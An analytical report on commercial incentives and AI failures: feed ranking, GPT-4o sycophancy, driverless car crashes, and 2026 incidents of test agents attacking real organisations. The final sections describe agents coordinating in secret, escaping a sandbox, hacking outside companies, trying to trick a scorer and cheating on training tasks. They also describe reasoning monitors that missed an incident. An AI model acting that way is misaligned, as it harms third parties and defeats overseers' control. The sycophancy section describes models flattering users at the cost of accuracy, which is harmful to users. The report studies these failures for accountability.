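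The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those shown fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those shown more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years' rise in party hostility in the United States. This comparison makes a two-degree change sound large, and nobody measured whether the change lasted. Still, most participants reported no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

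The effect on usage matters most for the incentive view, and the evidence is mixed. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in visits, likes or reshares. People with the cleaner feed liked 4.15 per cent of posts, against 4.96 per cent in the control group, but with 727 people in that part of the study, the difference could have been chance. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

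A loss that researchers can barely detect may still matter to a large company. If a platform earned $50bn a year from advertising and its revenue fell in proportion to the time users spent on it, a 1 per cent drop in that time would cost it $500m. But hostile political posts did not get more engagement than moderate ones, so a platform that promoted moderate ones instead might lose very little.

Turning off engagement ranking altogether is a much less promising repair. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not change significantly. A company that refused this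 change would be protecting its revenue, but it could also fairly argue that the change doesn't work.

### A flattering version of ChatGPT

Chatbot makers also train their systems on signs of what users like. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that when someone jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

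OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During one stage of training, the model writes replies, and the company scores them using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

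The weights work much as they do in a feed. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. These figures are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

| | Main signal 90%, user ratings 10% | Main signal 60%, user ratings 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Flattering reply | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest reply with the first set of weights and the flattering one with the second.

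Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the new version in an A/B test, which compared it with the old one, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process had no test for it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

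Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and report that, by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Four employees said that users of this version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI says only that it looks at "usage patterns" in such tests.

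The accounts also differ on what the testers said. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it admitted. Both accounts are open to doubt, because the employees spoke anonymously and the company was defending its reputation.

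Users complained immediately. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was fully gone about four days after OpenAI finished releasing it.

Restoring the earlier version only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI said that this version had "more balanced behavior", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a March update, one of the versions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. The default model therefore remained sycophantic until August, though less so than the withdrawn update. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT,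 including three deaths, but these cases cannot establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused.

### Whether people prefer flattery

Despite the complaints in April, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that users do not generally dislike sycophancy, so the market may not punish it. They first gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. On average, the models' answers endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people's answers did. They also supported the user in 51 per cent of 2,000 disputes in which members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which developers have since replaced, so these figures describe the chatbots of 2025, not those of late 2026.

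In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up some of the chatbots to endorse the user's actions and others to disapprove. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbots rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the other group did, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again.

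Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, but their experiments only partly support this. They did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Without one, they could not rule out that participants disliked criticism more than they enjoyed praise. They also asked participants after a single conversation whether they planned to return, but did not observe whether anyone did. The employees' account of HH is more direct evidence about whether users come back, but OpenAI has not published the figures.

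Customers can reject flattery only when they notice it. Most people would recognise praise for a soggy cereal cafe as flattery, but participants in the experiments often described a chatbot that merely agreed with them as "objective" or "fair". If a defect is defined as something customers reject, only obvious flattery counts as one. Some of the harm also falls on people who never use the product. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 75 per cent of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those given sycophantic advice.

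### When companies accepted lower usage

In 2012 YouTube changed its ranking to favour time spent watching over the number of videos clicked on, and views fell by about 20 per cent almost immediately. In 2019 it decided to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. Later that year it reported that Americans were spending 70 per cent less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they did not subscribe to. It did not report what people watched instead, so total viewing time may not have fallen.

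Short tests can also exaggerate the losses from a repair. In 2022, Meta's analytics team described an experiment in which Facebook sent some people far fewer notifications. Those people visited less at first, but over about a year the loss reversed. A manager who judged the change after two weeks would have rejected it, although it was good for both the users and the company. Some repairs that hurt a company at first may therefore benefit it later, which gives companies a commercial reason to run longer tests.

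OpenAI took a clearer risk with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The new model was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. OpenAI said at launch that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on its own test, and acknowledged that such reductions can lower user satisfaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside researchers also found the model safer, although it could miss harmful patterns in long conversations.

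Some users said they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers the option of using GPT-4o again. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality. That alone does not mean it brought back sycophancy, since Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made no significant difference to how advice affected people's judgement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

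### Mistake or commercial choice

OpenAI withdrew the April update quickly, identified a likely cause within days, and began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. People who hold the engineering view can point to this response as good evidence that the company could fix the worst of the problem. But it is weak evidence that OpenAI would have done so if users had been happy, because the update had become a public joke and keeping it would probably have hurt the company more than withdrawing it.

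The launch also fits both explanations. OpenAI put the new version's popularity ahead of its testers' doubts, which fits the incentive view. But people at OpenAI could sincerely have taken the A/B test as proof that the new version was more helpful, just as the developers of the hospital algorithm may have assumed that spending reflected sickness. A non-profit laboratory that trained its model on thumbs-up ratings could have made the same mistake. Other evidence could distinguish between the two explanations.

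| Evidence | If a testing mistake was the main cause | If usage targets were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| What managers knew before the launch | They thought the testers were objecting to style | They knew the testers were objecting to flattery |
| A later version that is more sycophantic but brings people back more often | The company blocks it | The company releases it |
| A correction that loses users | The company keeps it | The company weakens it until usage recovers |

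The first row is unsettled because the accounts conflict. In the last row, Facebook's treatment of the "bad for the world" model is evidence of commercial motives, but OpenAI kept GPT-5, a less sycophantic model, as its default even after users complained, which is some evidence against them.

The middle row would be the most informative, since the company would have a test result and could no longer say it didn't know about the problem. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Outsiders could check that promise if OpenAI published the sycophancy scores and user return rates for both the versions it rejected and the versions it released.

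## Driverless cars as a test of both views

Outsiders know much more about driverless cars than about how OpenAI chooses between versions of ChatGPT. Since 2021, NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and federal investigators can examine a company's records after a serious crash. Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo all used machine learning to recognise what was on the road, but they made different choices about testing, supervision and disclosure.

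### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. A car at that speed can stop in about three and a half seconds within the braking limits Uber had set.

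The software lost this time because it kept changing how it classified her. It labelled her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving across the road.

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such moments because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not if it would only make one less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

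Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Before the crash, the companies had considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, their engineers made the two systems work together.

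Uber also changed its software to keep an object's path when the object's label changed, and to account for people crossing anywhere. In the company's own simulation, the September 2018 version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash. This is a strong example for the engineering view, because engineers found and fixed the fault in about six months.

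But Uber could have found the fault earlier. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained operators to watch for them. In autumn 2017 the company reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. It had no dedicated safety manager for the testing. It also rarely checked the videos of its operators, although its few checks had caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones.

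The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing cause. The NTSB's chairman said Uber "unfortunately did not make safety the top priority" (Insurance Journal, 2019). The investigators did not show that Uber had left jaywalkers out of its software's design to save money, but Uber chose faster testing over an extra safeguard when it removed the second operator. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

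### What Cruise did not tell regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had wrongly registered a collision from the side, and it was programmed to move out of traffic after that kind of collision.

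Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Nobody described it at those meetings. Staff had planned to show a video instead, but internet problems may have stopped some officials from seeing all of it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, and the company admitted to federal prosecutors in November 2024 that it had filed a false report.

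California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to correct how they respond to a collision. It later paid $1.5m to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine.

Those payments were tiny for a business that GM had spent more than $10bn on. Losing the permit did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers in its most important city. Cruise could fix the software fairly quickly, but that did not restore regulators' trust. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would need and the growing competition. The crash was probably not the only reason, but it had set Cruise back more than a year against its main rival.

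### Tesla's warnings to drivers

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must stay ready to take over. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because NHTSA thought Autopilot did too little to stop drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent warnings and further checks on drivers.

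In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation that had led to the recall, after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update were still crashing. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla could have limited Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for, but many customers liked being able to use it on other roads.

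The most important court case concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, which killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had Autopilot on but was pressing the accelerator while he reached for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury found the company one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243m, including $200m in punitive damages. Raji and colleagues had written three years earlier that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict.

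The trial judge upheld the award in February 2026. That month California's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped its threat to suspend Tesla's sales licence because the company had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing there. In March NHTSA upgraded its investigation of how Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, performs in poor visibility. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars.

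The award was a little less than Tesla's average daily revenue in 2024. A single verdict of that size is unlikely to change how the company designs its cars, though the prospect of many more might.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars. Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared its crashes with those of human drivers in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The paper covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. According to Waymo's summary of the paper, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

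The 95 per cent confidence interval for intersections ran from 87 to 99 per cent. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 85 per cent, but the interval was much wider, from 39 to 99 per cent, because there were so few such crashes.

Waymo's safety dashboard extends the comparison to June 2026 and 271.3 million miles. The table shows the company's estimate of how many crashes with any reported injury average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

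| Type of crash | Expected with average drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All types, including others | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |

These figures include crashes that other people caused. The improvement is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, perhaps because even a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

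The dashboard's figures imply that the driverless cars had three crashes causing serious injury or death, where average drivers would have had about 58. A fleet could plausibly have had three if its long-run average over this distance was anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes. That range is 85 to 99 per cent below the figure for human drivers, if the estimate of 58 is right.

### What makes the comparison difficult

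That estimate depends heavily on which roads the human drivers used. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its own rate in Phoenix is 0.56, which is 71 per cent below the local human rate but 92 per cent below San Francisco's. The company therefore uses local figures and gives more weight to the districts where it drives most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because it lacks data on when people drive.

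Waymo has to report even light contact, but many human crashes go unreported. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32 per cent of crashes that injure people, and Waymo increases the human crash figure to allow for this. Without the correction, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate that may not suit every city.

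The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The comparison also covers only ordinary streets, so it provides little evidence of how the cars perform on freeways or in snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have cited Waymo's use of pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation of the data.

Waymo has not driven far enough for a good comparison of deaths. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, which would mean about three over Waymo's distance. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver could easily have had one death or six. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no deadlier than human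 drivers. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but not without a death. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

Waymo produced most of these results itself, though it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the insurers' research body, made an independent comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes across four cities, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo opened its service to the public there only in 2025, so the Austin result is probably based on few miles. The institute counted a different kind of crash from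 Waymo, so the two percentages should not match, but both support the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

### Rare situations and a repair that may have failed

Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* points out that a software update can correct a whole fleet at once, while a person who drives past a school bus may not learn from it. But Waymo has had trouble with its cars making the same mistake.

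American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing. In 2025 the school district in Austin documented 19 times that Waymo's cars drove past a stopped bus, including once when a student was crossing. Waymo updated its software by November and filed a recall in December. In 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB is also investigating.

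Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks such problems will continue. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that there is a practically endless number of situations that a car's training data cover badly or not at all. Many are unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, it should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

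Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of rare situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 billion miles on average. It will meet one of them about every 100,000 miles. In 270 million miles, a fleet would have about 2,700 of these encounters, covering fewer than 3 per cent of the kinds. Even if its engineers permanently fixed every problem the first time it appeared, they would have removed less than 3 per cent of the risk. These numbers are invented, but they show why collecting more data may reduce the risk very slowly.

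Koopman adds that training a car on a known problem may not fix the problem, and cites the school buses as an example. He suspects this happens when a single network learns the whole task of driving, because engineers then struggle to work out which examples would correct a fault. Companies already rely on remote staff to help cars in confusing situations. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, and if the remote worker understands the scene, has time to act and makes the right decision. Koopman thinks robotaxis will need such help for a long time.

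His argument depends partly on defining edge cases broadly, as every mistake a driverless car makes unless equipment fails, so it is not surprising that they never run out. The harm they do matters more, and rare situations have not yet made Waymo's injury record worse. Its cars have now driven nearly five times as far as they had in the peer-reviewed study, and their advantage over human drivers in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists has stayed the same or grown slightly.

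Waymo's cars have still caused new problems as the service expanded. In 2026 California barred them from freeways after several entered construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States. It filed one recall over closed freeway lanes and another over police officers directing traffic by hand (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo said the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it did not yet have a remedy when it announced the recall. The company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

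### Whether safety paid

Narayanan and Kapoor see these four companies as evidence that safety can be good business. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that market success "has been strongly correlated with safety". Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the market. When they wrote, Cruise was about to close and Uber had been forced to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety partly caused these outcomes and that regulation played "a small but helpful role".

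The essay's own explanation of Cruise's failure suggests a larger role for regulators. It says that losing its licence was a big reason Cruise fell behind Waymo, and that the constant threat of such a loss restrained the other companies. The service stopped because a regulator halted it, not because passengers learned of the dragging and switched to a competitor. The essay is more persuasive as an argument that safety is profitable when an official can close an unsafe business. Elsewhere, it says that races to cut corners are common when companies can pass the consequences of poor safety to others.

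Four companies are also a very small sample for identifying a cause. Waymo may have succeeded partly because Alphabet could afford to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it was not yet clear how much Tesla's attitude to safety would harm the company. Since then, Tesla has lost the Florida case but has started a robotaxi service in Texas.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA on safety from late 2021, gives a much less favourable account of the regulators. In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly unless governments set clear rules. She found that federal and state agencies had too few people who understood the technology, and that industry had too much influence over the debate. One of her examples is a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in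 March 2023. Its software had estimated where the bus's rear end was from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and rejected correct readings from the car's laser sensor.

The Uber investigation supports Cummings. In 2018 Arizona had no process for checking whether a company's testing plans were safe, and NHTSA only invited companies to assess their own safety. NHTSA was also slow to act on Autopilot: it opened an investigation in August 2021, and the recall came more than two years later, in December 2023. But Cummings wrote before California suspended Cruise. The suspension showed that officials can discipline a company without much technical expertise, because they don't have to understand a neural network to see that a company has left something out of its account of a crash. They will find it harder to judge whether a car is safe before it hurts anyone.

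### Safeguards that other systems lack

Driverless car failures are easy to see. A crash leaves a damaged car, witnesses and often an injured person who knows what hit her, unlike the patients whom the hospital algorithm ranked too low. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar contrast with social media, where even researchers disagree about how much harm a feed has done. Driverless cars can also be compared with human drivers, whose crash rate is known, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often hiring managers wrongly reject good applicants.

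Companies must report crashes to NHTSA whether or not anyone complains, while New York City's hiring law lets employers decide for themselves whether they have anything to disclose. NHTSA can also press for a recall and then check whether the remedy worked, as it did with Tesla's driver warnings and the behavior of Waymo's cars around school buses. When Epic changed its sepsis model, no agency checked whether the new version found more patients in time.

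Permits give officials the most power because they let officials stop a service before a court has decided who was at fault. The Star's *AI and self-driving cars were once practically synonymous* (2024) notes that makers of driverless cars needed permits to test on public roads long before chatbots became a political issue. OpenAI needed no such permit to release the flattering version of GPT-4o.

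Even here, outsiders depend partly on what companies choose to publish. NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without both. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* uses Waymo's record because no other company has published data detailed enough for a fair comparison with human drivers.

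## Safety and competition among the leading AI laboratories

Most of what outsiders know about failures inside the leading AI laboratories comes from the laboratories themselves. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. The break-ins did not involve products in customers' hands, but the organisations were real and had not agreed to take part in the tests.

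### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of its systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running ExploitGym, 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they left messages for one another in a shared internal service, got onto the internet and looked for answers.

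Two employees of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents had worked out a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, but they had read the public paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would reject a code obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the code, so the attack did not raise their scores.

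The cause goes back to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Developers want the task done properly but can only reward an answer that passes a check, so the reward is a proxy for what they want. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, passed the check and received the reward. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

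Impossible tasks made the problem worse. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join the discussion.

Some of the remedies already existed. OpenAI monitored many training runs with a program that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not use the program on these tests. OpenAI says the version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Giving the model the standing instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around the test. OpenAI had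 left such protections off because it wanted to measure everything the model could do. These are the company's own estimates, made with hindsight, but they are fairly good evidence that it could have prevented this particular attack with tools it already had.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. OpenAI writes in its technical report that on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. The service broke down on 4 July, the security team repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

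The decision of 27 June matters more to the incentive view than anything the agents did. Staff may have misjudged some strange network traffic or been reluctant to interrupt work that the company wanted finished. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they could not determine which, because their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour and excluded the company's safeguards and repair plans.

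### Tests with an open connection

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, all involving tests from an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. One version, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real computers installed. Another, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and kept attacking it.

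Other companies then disclosed incidents of their own. Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors, whereas in OpenAI's an agent had exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet. Meta's spokesperson blamed the error on Irregular, which ran the test, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). According to a press report that Willison also quotes, Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in a test that Irregular ran.

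| Developer | Whose systems the agents entered | First public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a few accounts elsewhere and OpenAI itself | Agents exploited unknown flaws to get out of a closed test |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, with a further incident found later | Misconfigured test at Irregular |
| Meta | One company | Misconfigured test at Irregular |
| Google | Three companies | Test run by Irregular |

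An open connection is a very simple engineering error, and a shared supplier helps explain why several developers had similar accidents within months. Anthropic at first took this view, writing in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its makers intend.

In a later, longer assessment, Anthropic revised its explanation and reported a fourth incident, which occurred in January. It wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and altered the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the open connection and two faults in the model: it interpreted evidence in whatever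 way let it continue, and it was willing to do harm to finish its task.

A later incident supports the revised explanation. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the incident could not be blamed on a misconfiguration. Meta's explanation may be as incomplete as Anthropic's first one was.

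Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. In its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. This is a large improvement, but it does not fix the problem. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled it too, but live monitors that block actions did catch it.

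The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and has asked for independent investigators to look into the causes of the worst ones. According to their detailed accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic had both switched off the protections they give customers, given agents tasks they could not complete as intended, and failed to watch these tests closely enough to intervene. Engineers know how to correct all of these problems, but they do not yet know how to train an agent that reliably stops when it should.

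### Training tasks that reward cheating

Faulty training tasks are the closest thing to a known cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that could be passed by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations. The model misbehaved less before this training. Anthropic says that faulty tasks are not the only cause, and the simulations cannot show how often such a model would attack a real target.

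Engineers can repair a faulty training task once they find it, but by the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing tasks faster than its systems could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks for human review, and reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. In April the company froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks then in use and returned them to training only after repairs.

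Speed partly caused this failure, and competition is an obvious reason for a laboratory to hurry, though a laboratory with no rivals might also be impatient to see what its next model could do. OpenAI says that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task has a proper solution.

### Pauses and a shelved release

Both companies made sacrifices to address these problems. OpenAI shut down the model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and announced the pause on 18 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and wrote that the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI added that a significant number of other jobs remained paused until they met stricter security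 rules.

On 31 August, Anthropic became the second leading laboratory to disclose pauses of its own, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. It had suspended outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier training tasks. It told Axios that it needed the time to install live monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features, as part of an effort that began in April, before the incidents came to light.

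These pauses are evidence against the strong version of the incentive view, but they were short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. Both companies also had strong selfish reasons to pause, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits, new laws or the loss of business customers.

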